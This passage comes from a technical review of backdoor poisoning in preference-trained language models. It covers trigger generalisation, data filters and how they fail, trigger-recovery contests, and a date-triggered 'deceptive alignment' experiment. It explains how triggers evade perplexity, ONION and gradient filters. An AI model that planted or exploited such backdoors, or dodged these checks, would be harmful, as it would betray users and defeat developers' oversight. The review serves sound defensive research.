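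| 10% | 2,000 random angry sentences | 78.0% | 62.6% | 65.2% | 27.1% |
| 10% | GREAT, 2,000 sentences | 83.9% | 82.6% | 84.8% | 26.4% |

A single random sentence hardly generalised as a trigger. At a 10% poisoning rate, models poisoned with one gave harmful answers to 55.8% of prompts with other angry sentences, compared with 53.2% for the "SUDO" model, whose poisoned pairs contained no angry sentences. With 200 test prompts, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

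A single representative sentence did better, at 65.1%. So a static trigger can have some effect even when its exact wording changes, and the size of that effect depends on which sentence is chosen.

The 20-point gap between GREAT and 2,000 random sentences is surprisingly large. Each set contains more than two fifths of the same 4,700 sentences, so the two should cover a similar range. The gap is 13 points on Llama-3.2-1B and 7 on OPT-1.3B.

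GREAT worked as well on new topics as on familiar ones. It also worked with fear instead of anger. On Llama-3.2-3B at 10%, it succeeded with 80.0% of trained fearful triggers and 79.8% of unseen ones. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the victim's model. When Dutta and colleagues used OPT-1.3B to choose the sentences for an attack on Llama-3.2-1B at 10%, the unseen-trigger success rate fell only from 75.8% to 69.5%.

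### What 51.2% measures

The 51.2% figure measures how often a model poisoned with "SUDO" helps with a violent request when the prompt contains an unrelated angry sentence instead of the trigger. The model's poisoned data contained no angry sentences from GREAT, so the fall from 87.4% to 51.2% doesn't show how well "SUDO" generalises to them.

The right comparison would be with an unpoisoned model given the same angry, violent prompts, but Dutta and colleagues again give no figure for one. The unintended harm rate can't replace it, because most of the prompts used to measure that rate are not violent, and the violent ones have no angry sentence attached.

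The other results suggest that these models often help with violent requests no matter what sentence follows them. The "SUDO" model and the models poisoned with one random angry sentence score almost the same on new angry sentences. In the experiments with fear, a Llama-3.2-3B model poisoned with "SUDO" at 10% gave harmful answers to 50.0% of violent prompts with fearful sentences, close to the 45.8% for angry ones. The "SUDO" models' rates with angry sentences under PPO were similar.

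Some of this harm probably comes from the poisoning. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% increased the "SUDO" models' harmful answers to angry prompts by 4 to 12 points, depending on the model. That suggests the backdoor slightly affects answers to violent prompts even without the trigger. Without an unpoisoned model for comparison, nobody can say how much of the remaining harm was there from the start.

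The two attacks look much more alike when the "SUDO" model is used as a rough baseline. On Llama-3.1-8B, that model's rate of harmful answers is 36 points higher with "SUDO" than with an angry sentence. With unseen angry sentences, the GREAT model's rate is 34 points higher than the "SUDO" model's. GREAT has therefore made anger in general about as effective a trigger as "SUDO" is for someone who knows the word.

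It is less clear whether real users would activate GREAT's backdoor. The same model generated the unseen trigger sentences and the training ones, using the same instructions. The tests also attach these sentences to prompts at random, so a question about robbing a casino can end with a complaint about a playbook. A real user would more likely be angry about something related to the request.

A small test with conversations comes closer, since it uses messages that an angry person might write. Dutta and colleagues asked a poisoned Llama-3.2-1B violent questions, which it usually deflected or refused. In their examples, it refused again after a calm follow-up but gave harmful answers after an angry one. They say a substantial fraction of the trials ended this way but give no rate, and they warn that such a small model is not always coherent.

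### Rewritten prompts as triggers

AdvBDGen, a method by Pathmanathan and colleagues, uses a different trigger for every prompt. One language model, the generator, rewrites prompts, and two others, the detectors, classify prompts as rewritten or original. The generator scores higher when a rewritten prompt keeps its meaning, when the larger detector identifies it, and when the smaller detector misses it. The smaller detector is meant to stop the generator from using a constant string as the trigger.

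The variety of triggers makes the backdoor harder to plant. On Mistral 7B, AdvBDGen had an attack success rate of 29% with 1% of the data poisoned, 46% with 3%, and 57% with 5%. The fixed sentence "Now answer the question." had a higher success rate at all three poisoning levels, most clearly at 1%.

To find out how many versions of a trigger would work, Pathmanathan and colleagues had the generator produce 100 rewrites for each of 512 test prompts. Between 40% and 60% of the rewrites activated the backdoor, depending on how much randomness they allowed the generator. In one set of runs, 61% of the rewrites worked at the lowest setting, but only 10% were distinct. At the highest setting, 46% worked and 99% were distinct. The 46% rate is the better measure of whether the backdoor accepts variants, since repeated copies of one working rewrite don't show that it does.

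Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried informal rephrasings as triggers, written by a language model that hadn't been trained with their detectors. Only 10% to 20% of these variants worked. That may be no better than chance, since about 16% of an unpoisoned model's answers would probably count as successes. Varying a trigger therefore doesn't automatically make it flexible, because the model has to learn what the variants have in common, and it didn't reliably learn informality at these poisoning rates. When they trained the rephrasing model with their detectors, its rephrasings became effective triggers.

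These variants are not edits of a static trigger but further rewrites from the generator that produced the hundreds or thousands of different rewrites in the poisoned data. The model had therefore already been trained on many forms of the trigger, whereas a model poisoned with "SUDO" is trained on only one.

### Small edits to a fixed trigger

There is much less evidence on edits to a static trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues concede in an appendix that static triggers "do exhibit some immunity to small perturbations, but they lack consistency". They add that Anthropic's researchers had reported a similar tolerance in a backdoor triggered by a deployment tag. They suggest that this partial tolerance explains why retraining doesn't completely remove a static backdoor, but they don't report a success rate for any particular edit.

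AdvBDGen's main criticism is that the attacker has no systematic way to find the edits that work, whereas its own generator can keep producing candidates. This advantage matters only once a developer has discovered and blocked the original trigger, because until then an attacker with a working trigger doesn't need another.

As a rough test, Pathmanathan and colleagues used Google's translation service to translate triggered prompts into French, Russian or Spanish and back into English. Both the fixed sentence and AdvBDGen's triggers kept some of their effect. But a sentence as simple as "Now answer the question." may come back word for word, so the test may have barely changed it. They warn that rare words can get lost in translation, which would be bad for a trigger like "SUDO", but they ran this test only on the fixed sentence and their own triggers.

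### PoisonBench's broader results

The best evidence that strings absent from the poisoned data can activate a backdoor comes from PoisonBench, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues. Besides the attack that makes a model mention a chosen name, it has a task in which the same trigger, "What do you think?", makes the model's answers worse in one respect: helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or following instructions.

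For this task, they poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that rates answers separately on these four qualities. They flipped the labels of pairs in which the two answers differed most on the targeted quality but had similar overall ratings. They used the same 22 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and scored the answers with an independent reward model.

| Targeted quality | Smallest drop in score with the trigger | Largest drop in score with the trigger |
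|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21.2 | 57.7 |
| Following instructions | 15.3 | 47.5 |
| Truthfulness | 1.9 | 20.1 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 11.6 |

Without the trigger, the targeted score usually stayed within 2 points of a clean model's. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, mentions of a chosen name rose by an average of 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

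Changing the training method helped only a little. Fu and colleagues compared five preference-training methods on Llama-2-7B, using Anthropic's data. The trigger lowered scores by an average of 30.0 points under DPO and 22.7 under IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting. The drop was 28.6 points under rDPO, a variant designed to cope with wrong labels. The rDPO result is further evidence that tolerance of random labelling errors does not protect against a trigger.

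They also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found what they call a log-linear relationship. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla, $r$ is the poisoning rate as a fraction, and log is the natural logarithm. The line gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.07% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3%, and 79% at 5%.

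Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can greatly change a model's behaviour. Their formula implies nearly the opposite for this attack, since the effect stays tiny at low poisoning rates and then grows very quickly. The formula also can't hold at every rate, because the fitted line for the same model's mentions of Trump predicts a frequency of 189% at a poisoning rate of 3%.

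### Years and version numbers that were never poisoned

In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to every training prompt. They poisoned 3% of the pairs, half with "Current year: 2024" and half with "Current year: 2025". The clean pairs used 2022 or 2023. They then tested the models with years that had not appeared in training. The table shows the helpfulness scores of the answers.

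| Year in the prompt | Role in training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Absent | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2021 | Absent | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2022 | Clean | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| 2023 | Clean | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| 2024 | Poisoned | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| 2025 | Poisoned | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| 2026 | Absent | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 | Absent | 32.1 | 18.7 |

The models treated 2026 and 2027 almost exactly like the poisoned years, and 2020 and 2021 like the clean ones. When the attack targeted truthfulness instead, the unseen later years lowered Llama-3-8B's score more than the poisoned years did, to about 53, compared with 62 for 2024 and 58 for 2025.

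An experiment with version numbers had a similar result. The poisoned pairs used v1.1 and v1.2, and the clean pairs used v0.8 and v0.9. On Qwen-1.5-14B, helpfulness was about 37 for v1.3 and v1.4, the same as for v1.1 and v1.2, and about 62 for v0.6 and v0.7. This result is less convincing than that of the year experiment because the cue is simpler: every poisoned version starts with 1 and every clean one with 0. The years all start with "202", so the models had to use the last digit.

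Neither the attacker nor the user has to type a date trigger, because many chatbots receive the date along with the user's message. The backdoor could therefore activate when the year changes, if it tolerated the developer's date format. Fu and colleagues call the result a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once deployed. The experiment shows that a model can tie its behaviour to a date and extend the pattern to later dates. But the flipped labels taught the model the bad behaviour directly, so the experiment doesn't show a model choosing to deceive anyone.

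The year experiment shows that a backdoor can be triggered by a string that did not appear in its training data. It is weaker evidence about a single static trigger, because the models saw two poisoned years and two clean ones in the same format, which was enough to infer a rule. A model that has seen only the trigger "SUDO" has no comparable set of examples from which to infer one.

On the other hand, a model poisoned with "SUDO" has no training examples that teach it to ignore "sudo" or "SUDOO". In the year experiment, nearly all the pairs were near misses of this kind with honest labels, so the models learned to distinguish them from the trigger. With a static trigger, the model only has to separate prompts that contain the string from prompts that contain nothing like it, and a loose match does this as well as an exact one. A developer who discovers a static trigger and blocks only the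 exact string could therefore leave the attacker with variants that still work.

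## Tests of filters on poisoned training data

A developer who finds the trigger before training can prevent the backdoor by deleting the pairs that contain it. Tests only partly support the claim, often made in papers on RLHF backdoors, that rare tokens such as "SUDO" are easy to find. Filters that check the text can pick out an odd word but may also flag many clean prompts. Filters that use a model's internal signals missed most of the poisoned preference data, even when the trigger was a fixed string.

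### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20.

Dutta and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to measure how two kinds of trigger changed the perplexity of 50 samples. Adding "SUDO" raised perplexity by 59%, while adding one of GREAT's angry sentences raised it by only 2.7%. The angry sentence is longer, but its words are about as predictable as the rest of the prompt.

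The rise in perplexity depends heavily on prompt length, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. If a 20-token prompt has a perplexity of 20, adding a single-token trigger with a probability of about 3 in a million raises the perplexity by 59%. In a 100-token prompt with the same starting perplexity, the same trigger raises it by about 10%.

A filter can also measure only the finished prompt's perplexity, not how much the attacker raised it. If honest prompts have perplexities from 10 to 100, a poisoned prompt whose perplexity rises from 20 to 32 is still well within the normal range. We therefore can't infer from the 59% figure what share of "SUDO" prompts a filter would catch.

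In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan and colleagues plotted the perplexities of prompts with and without triggers, measured with GPT-2 and Gemma 2B. Rare-word triggers like "SUDO" gave prompts high perplexity, and the researchers conclude that a filter could remove such prompts. Prompts that began with "Now answer the question." had perplexities similar to those of ordinary prompts. *AdvBDGen* also reports these results only as plots, with no threshold or detection rate.

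### ONION

ONION, a method that Fanchao Qi and colleagues published in 2021, looks for the odd word itself. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls:

$$f_i = \mathrm{PPL}(x) - \mathrm{PPL}(x \text{ without word } i)$$

A large $f_i$ means the text reads more naturally without word $i$. The defender sets a threshold, treats any word whose $f_i$ exceeds it as a possible trigger, and deletes either the word or the whole example.

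Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, tested ONION on two Chinese-English translation datasets that they had poisoned with the rare words "QC", "Qt" and "GF". They set its threshold to zero, the setting for a defender who knows nothing about the data. ONION flagged all of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate from about 91% to zero. But it also flagged 76.5% of the clean examples in one dataset and 85.4% in the other, and fewer than one in 25 of the flagged examples contained a trigger.

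With a threshold of zero, the filter flags any example containing a word whose deletion makes the text even slightly more natural, and most clean sentences contain such a word. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but could miss triggers.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results with ONION on question answering. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four datasets in which 10% of the examples contained a trigger, either rare words such as "cf" or a fixed sentence. The model learned to add a malicious link to its answers. They used ONION to delete suspicious words from the inputs, so a false alarm removed part of a question.

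| Dataset | Attack success with rare words, before and after ONION | Attack success with a fixed sentence, before and after ONION | Accuracy in the rare-word test, before and after ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 85% → 6% | 50% → 1% | 39% → 26% |
| FreebaseQA | 99% → 91% | 97% → 91% | 63% → 51% |
| CoQA | 99% → 96% | 98% → 97% | 74% → 63% |
| NQ | 98% → 92% | 99% → 83% | 75% → 57% |

ONION is designed to find odd words, but it did not reliably remove "cf", which is about as odd as a trigger can be. On three of the four datasets, the rare-word backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. ONION seems to have deleted enough useful words to damage the answers while leaving most of the triggers in place. The threshold may explain much of the difference from Chen and colleagues' result.

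Dutta and colleagues set their ONION threshold using 50 clean and 50 backdoored examples. A developer who already had 50 confirmed examples of the attack could identify the trigger from them and would have little need for ONION.

### Counting repeated phrases

Another weakness of a static trigger is that it repeats. An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and a developer can count how often each one occurs. If an attacker poisons 5% of 42,537 prompts with "Now answer the question.", that exact sentence appears in about 2,100 of them. Few sentences in unpoisoned prompts would be so common. GREAT avoids this problem by varying its trigger sentences.

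*AdvBDGen* confirms that the fixed sentence stands out. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared how often the most frequent n-gram occurred in poisoned and clean prompts, and found a large difference for this trigger. But the test requires the developer to have already isolated a set of prompts on which the model misbehaves. Finding a phrase that recurs throughout such a set is much easier than finding it in a whole dataset.

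They report that rare-word triggers escape this test, even though "SUDO" also appears in every poisoned prompt. A likely reason is that each prompt has different words before "SUDO", so no multi-word phrase containing it repeats, and the most frequent single words are always ones like "the". A developer could instead compare each word's count with its frequency in ordinary text. "SUDO" would then stand out, because a word that people hardly ever use would occur hundreds or thousands of times.

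Counting becomes less useful as the poisoning rate falls. The fixed sentence appears about 425 times at a 1% rate and about 212 times at 0.5%. An ordinary opening such as "What is the best way to" could plausibly occur as often in a dataset of this size. Software may also insert the same text, such as a date line or a standard instruction, into every prompt. An attacker who picks a phrase that ordinary users already write, like "What do you think?" in *PoisonBench*, can hide some of the repetition among genuine uses, though a very common phrase makes a weaker trigger.

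### The cost of false alarms

Most of these experiments use Anthropic's harmlessness data, which consists of English conversations with crowdworkers. "SUDO" is probably more conspicuous there than in a commercial dataset with code, product names, typos and several languages. The lower-case command "sudo" is common in programming questions.

Even a fairly accurate filter produces many false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a filter catches every poisoned prompt and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it would flag 212 poisoned prompts and about 2,100 clean ones. At the 76.5% false-alarm rate that Chen and colleagues measured, it would flag more than 32,000 clean prompts, and deleting them would leave less than a quarter of the dataset.

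Among clean prompts, a perplexity filter is most likely to remove those written in dialect, with bad spelling, or in languages the scoring model knows poorly. These prompts help teach the chat model to refuse harmful requests from people who write that way. Safety data may also include strange strings to prepare the model for users who try to get past its refusals with them.

Filters can also miss poisoned examples in code. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a filter that checks the meaning and structure of each example in the fine-tuning data of models that write hardware designs. The filter reduced the attack success rate only from 94% to 91% on one model and from 96% to 94% on another.

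Instead of deleting every prompt a filter flags, a developer could group the flagged prompts by the word that caused the flag. A typing error or unusual name might cause one or two flags, whereas "SUDO" would cause hundreds, so a person could spot it in minutes. None of these studies tested this combination of ONION and counting, which would make the high false-alarm rate much less of a problem.

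### Claims of easy detection

Most claims that rare tokens are easy to detect in preference data rest on little measurement. Dutta and colleagues call them "easy to detect", but their evidence is the average rise in perplexity on 50 samples. They tested six existing defences against GREAT's angry sentences and none against "SUDO", so the results can't show that "SUDO" is easier to catch. Wang and colleagues only suggest that such words could reveal the poison. *AdvBDGen* provides more evidence, with plots showing that rare words raise perplexity, but none of the three studies reports how much "SUDO" poison a filter would catch in preference data and how many unpoisoned pairs it would flag.

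Dutta and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.2, look for poisoned samples in a mixture of 450 honest samples from Anthropic's dataset and 50 poisoned with angry sentences. In one test they told it only about backdoors in general, in another they told it that the triggers were emotional, and in a third they also told it to look for anger unrelated to the request. It caught more of the poisoned samples and raised fewer false alarms as the instructions became more specific. They didn't test a stray "SUDO" at the end of a request, which might be much easier to notice without any hints.

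*SAFER* (2025) lists three other recent methods, COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM, which filter preference data for unreliable labels using simple rules or several models. It also notes an earlier attack that got past conventional defences by flipping only 0.3% of the labels. rDPO's poor result in *PoisonBench* suggests that methods for handling bad labels in general may do little against a trigger.

### Filters that look inside the model

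A defender can look at how a model processes the prompts instead of reading them. In their DPO study, Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three filters of this kind, all with a track record in image classification. In each test, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, which was enough to create a working backdoor.

The first is called *spectral signatures*. The defender takes the numbers in the model's last layer for each example $i$, written as a vector $h_i$, and finds the direction $v$ along which these vectors vary most. Each example then gets the score

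$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector, and the defender removes the examples with the highest scores. In an image classifier, the trigger becomes a strong signal in the last layer because it decides the class, so poisoned images lie far out along $v$. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such separation in language models.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to find the poison by clustering gradients. In earlier work on images, harmful examples formed small, isolated groups early in training, and a defender could drop them. The researchers sorted the last-layer gradients of a Llama 7B model into 5 or 10 clusters after two, three and four epochs. The few clusters that were mostly poison contained only one to five examples, so removing them would have made almost no difference to a backdoor with about 2,100 poisoned pairs.

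The remaining filter removes the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that wrong labels are hard for a model to fit. On Mistral 7B, removing the top 10% left most of the poisoned pairs in the data, whether the attacker had chosen which pairs to poison at random, by DPO score, or with gradients.

This filter is weak because a clean reward model disagrees with about a quarter of the honest labels in this dataset, or some 10,500 pairs. It would also disagree with about three quarters of the flipped labels, or 1,600 pairs. If a developer removed every pair on which the model and the label disagreed, only about one in eight of the removed pairs would be poisoned.

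Training on the poison can reverse the signal, because a flipped label has a high loss under a clean model but a low loss under a model that has learned the trigger. The DPO loss is 3.05 for a pair with a margin of −3 and 0.05 for one with a margin of +3. The reversal probably explains why removing the examples with the lowest loss worked better against pairs selected by DPO score, catching about 60% of them. Those pairs contrast the two answers most sharply, so the model can fit them with a large margin. Low-loss removal caught little of the poison that the attacker had chosen at random or with gradients.

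Removing even 60% of the selected pairs would probably not be enough to prevent a strong backdoor. About 850 would remain, or 2% of the original dataset, and in the same study, poisoning 1% had already given Mistral a strong backdoor.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) found a similar weakness in preference data for image generators. Filters using a reward model's scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs while flagging 5% of the clean ones, barely better than choosing pairs at random. The attack has no fixed text trigger, so the result is stronger evidence about reward scores as a warning sign than about trigger words like "SUDO".

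### Gradient filters that work on fixed outputs

Gradients can reveal poison in other settings. GradSentry, Zhao and colleagues' own filter, calculates the gradient of the model's output layer for each example and measures how evenly it spreads over different directions. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{16}$ are the strengths of the 16 main directions (the largest singular values of the gradient matrix) and $p_j$ is each one's share of the total, the score is

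$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

The score is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher, and they place the threshold in the gap between the low and high scores.

GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, including those with the rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers that ONION missed, and the attack success rate fell to zero. It removed very few clean examples from FreebaseQA, but nearly half of the examples it removed from WebQA were clean.

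These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and every poisoned answer ended with the same message and link. Zhao and colleagues argue that the gradient of a poisoned example spreads out because the model has to learn both the normal task and the trigger from it. The added message may be a simpler explanation. The gradient is a sum with one term per token, so adding a sentence to a short answer can spread the gradient over more directions even if the prompt contains no trigger.

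Chen and colleagues developed a filter that groups similar answers together. It caught at least 97.6% of the rare-word poison, with no measurable false alarms, by finding the sentence that all the poisoned answers shared. This limits its use on poisoned preference pairs, where the attacker swaps two answers that were already in the dataset, so there is no repeated message to find.

Gradient clustering was less dependable, even with fixed outputs. GraCeFul, which clusters gradients, caught 88% to 100% of the poison in Zhao and colleagues' tests. In two cases using Chen and colleagues' translation data, it caught only 49% and 84% of the rare-word poison, and the backdoor survived both times.

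### Reading the text and checking the model

The results for text filters and internal filters are compatible because the two measure different things. "SUDO" is an extremely unusual word, but the answers in a poisoned pair are as varied as those in any other pair. A language model's last layer mostly serves to predict the next token, so the largest differences in that layer probably reflect topic and wording more than one word in the prompt. The DPO study's claim that its attacks evade existing filters covers only internal filters, since Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't run a perplexity or word-count filter there.

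The trigger must leave some trace inside a backdoored model, because the model couldn't act on the trigger without processing it differently somewhere. The three filters looked for this difference without knowing which word to examine, and they missed it because it was too small or in the wrong place.

A word suggested by a text filter is simple to test. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a check that inserts a known trigger at the end of the prompt and scores both answers again. One comparison of the scores with and without the word shows whether the preference flips. Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model would clearly fail this check even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, where "SUDO" lowered its accuracy by 32 points.

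A developer could also check the suspicious pairs by removing the word and comparing the reward model's preferences with the labels. Suppose a word occurs in 212 pairs. The model's preferences should match about 157 of the labels if none were flipped, but only about 55 if an attacker flipped them all. The gap is about 16 times the standard deviation expected from chance. This calculation assumes that, with the word removed, the model is as accurate on these prompts as on new ones, which may not hold because it was trained on them.

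This check would be much weaker against a trigger like "How", because most labels on prompts with that trigger are unflipped, and the flipped ones are on pairs that the reward model scores about equally.

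## Tests that recover or remove triggers in trained models

A company that downloads a finished chat model usually can't filter the training data because it has no access to it. It can search the model for a trigger, or train the model further to break the link between the trigger and the behaviour. In tests so far, searchers often found strings that made a backdoored model behave harmfully, but they found the attacker's planted string less often. Retraining on a known static trigger weakened the backdoor without fully removing it.

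### The SaTML contest

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The organisers trained five copies of LLaMA-2 7B, each with a different trigger, using the method from the "SUDO" study. To make the backdoors strong, they poisoned 25% of the preference data, or about 10,500 conversations per model.

Entrants received the five models, a clean reward model, the training prompts and answers, and code for scoring a string. They knew that every model had a trigger and that it went at the end of the prompt. Their strings had to be 5 to 15 tokens long. A month before the deadline, the organisers also told them that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

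Each team submitted one string per model, and the lowest score won:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} r_\phi\big(x,\, M_j(x+s_j)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a private set of about 2,300 test prompts, $M_j(x+s_j)$ is model $j$'s answer to prompt $x$ with the team's string $s_j$ attached, and $r_\phi$ is the clean reward model. The rules barred strings that contained instructions of their own or that always produced the same harmful text.

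The score was 12.0 with no strings and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team, TML, reached −33.4, which is 91% of the distance between the two. Kryštof Mitka came second with −29.7 (84%), and the team Cod came third with −20.4 (65%). Most of the other nine entries were much weaker. In the organisers' trial on 500 other prompts, random strings scored 4.2, and four of the 12 entries did about as badly or worse.

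The next table shows the lowest average reward that any team reached on each model.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger | Best entry | Best entry's string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | primitiveVigentDragakh |
| A jumble of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | Word fragments with some of the same punctuation |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | broL4bbIll |
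| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | A long run of unrelated word fragments |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | GlobalWarmingIsReal |

Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and all of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except the exclamation mark. On two other models, teams recovered fragments of the trigger. Nobody found any recognisable part of "CalatheaOrnata" or a string with nearly the same effect.

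A string scores well if it makes the model give harmful answers, even if it isn't the planted trigger. TML's string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model shares no token with the trigger and made the answers more harmful than the trigger did. The string works more like an ordinary jailbreak than a recovered trigger. If a developer retrained the model to ignore it, the planted trigger might still work.

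### What made the search easier

The models' vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, which allows roughly $3\times10^{22}$ strings of five tokens and $4\times10^{67}$ of fifteen. TML started from random tokens, replaced them one at a time, and kept each change that lowered the reward. This works only if a partly correct string already has some effect. Even then, a five-token string has 160,000 possible single-token changes, and testing each one means generating and scoring answers.

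TML and Mitka both reduced the number of tokens to search by comparing the five models. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, called its embedding, which training adjusts. All five models started from the same base, so if a token's embedding in one model differs unusually from its embedding in the other four, the token probably appeared unusually often in that model's data. For four of the models, TML's comparison left 33 to 62 candidate tokens. With 62 candidates, there are 310 ways to change one token in a five-token string.

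The comparison worked worst on the "CalatheaOrnata" model, where it left 480 candidates. On the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model, Mitka's version picked out the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and he guessed the rest using the hint about readable English. Only he and TML broke that model, with average rewards of −7.3 and −6.7. The next best entry averaged −1.2.

Cod did not use the comparison. It generated new strings from its five best and favoured those that made the opening words of a harmful answer more likely. This worked reasonably well on four models but failed on the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

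Rando and colleagues concede that a real defender is unlikely to have several models with the same starting point and different poison. A defender could compare a suspect model's embeddings with those of its public base model, but ordinary fine-tuning changes embeddings too. The five contest models shared nearly all their training data, so most of those ordinary changes would have cancelled out when the models were compared with each other. Some fine-tuning methods, including the usual form of LoRA, don't change the embeddings, so a comparison with the base model would find no difference.

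In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan and colleagues object that entrants also knew the trigger's position and maximum length and had a clean reward model. They argue that the search becomes intractable without a length limit. In an exhaustive search, length matters far more than position, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 32,000, while a 20-token prompt has only 21 places to insert one.

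Trigger length mattered less in practice. TML got its best results when it searched only for five-token strings, because a string doesn't have to match the whole trigger to set off the backdoor. A defender could also replace the clean reward model with another language model that judges the answers. The contest's high poisoning rate is a more serious limitation. At 5%, a trigger's tokens would appear a fifth as often and might change the embeddings much less, but the contest did not test this.

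### Near misses that still worked

The entries are also some of the best evidence on whether a static trigger still works after small changes. "GlobalWarmingIsReal" without its exclamation mark had 98% of the planted trigger's effect on the reward. "GlobalactlyidesIsReal", which replaces "Warming" with junk, had 91%. On the "SpyL4bb" model, "broL4bbIll" had 97%.

The backdoors in these models did not require the exact trigger string. Near misses lowered the average reward on the same two models by 7.5 to 9.1 points, while random strings lowered it by only 1.0 and 1.4, so the fragments of the trigger must account for most of the effect. But the teams selected their strings because they worked, so the results don't show what share of all small edits would work. A backdoor planted with less poisoned data might also require a closer match to the trigger.

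### Searching for an unknown trigger

In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a larger benchmark they built. They trained a few hundred backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the tests they describe, the trigger was either the single token "pls" or a suffix related to Biden, and the planted behaviour was to stop refusing harmful requests or to write with a particular sentiment. They planted the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF.

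Their defender has the model's weights but not its training data, and knows what behaviour to look for. They argue that the defender must know this because a search for every conditional behaviour would turn up many harmless ones. For example, a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor.

One test added candidate strings to harmful requests, one at a time, and counted how often the model complied. The candidates were a prepared list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens, a small part of these models' vocabularies. The planted trigger had a high success rate on most models, including rates in the high 90s (percent) for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. But many other tokens worked too, and on Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. A developer could see from these results that something was wrong with the models, but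 not which token was the planted trigger.

Hughes and colleagues then tried GCG, a method that uses the model's gradients to build a string that produces a chosen behaviour. It found jailbreaks but recovered the planted trigger in 0% of cases. A version that also rewarded strings for disturbing the internal direction associated with refusal found more effective jailbreaks, but its recovery rate was also 0%.

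A third method recovered the trigger 42% of the time, a large improvement on zero. It uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes, to measure how much a single token alters the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. The idea is that a jailbreak only lowers the tendency to refuse, whereas a planted trigger disconnects that tendency from those weights. Hughes and colleagues don't report how often it would wrongly flag a token in a clean model. The method also scans single tokens, so a trigger sentence such as "Now answer the question." would be harder to recover.

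The benchmark's models had side effects that a careful attacker would avoid. They were more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, changed by −7.5 to +10 points. Hughes and colleagues attribute these effects to inexpensive fine-tuning and doubt that anyone would deploy such models. A backdoor planted through preference data might have fewer side effects, which would leave testers with fewer warning signs but also fewer false leads.

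### Traces of "SUDO" inside a reward model

No entry in the SaTML contest relied only on reading the model's internal workings. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tries such a method on a 7B reward model with "SUDO" in 10% of its training data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

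For each preference pair, the researchers averaged the features over each answer and took the absolute difference between the averages. They then trained a small classifier to tell from these differences whether the trigger had reversed the model's preference. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, it was right 92.7% of the time, while the same classifier using the model's raw activity was right 54.3% of the time, little better than chance. On pairs of true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, the classifier was right 99.3% of the time using the features and 88.7% using raw activity.

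The classifier needs training examples that contain the trigger, and a developer who already has such examples can find "SUDO" by reading them. The result is more useful as evidence that the backdoor leaves a clear trace in the model than as a detection method, even though the last-layer filters in the DPO study did not detect a trace.

An accuracy of 92.7% would also be too low for using the classifier to detect triggers in practice. If 100 of 100,000 pairs contained the trigger, and the classifier made errors equally often with and without it, the classifier would correctly flag about 93 pairs and wrongly flag about 7,300.

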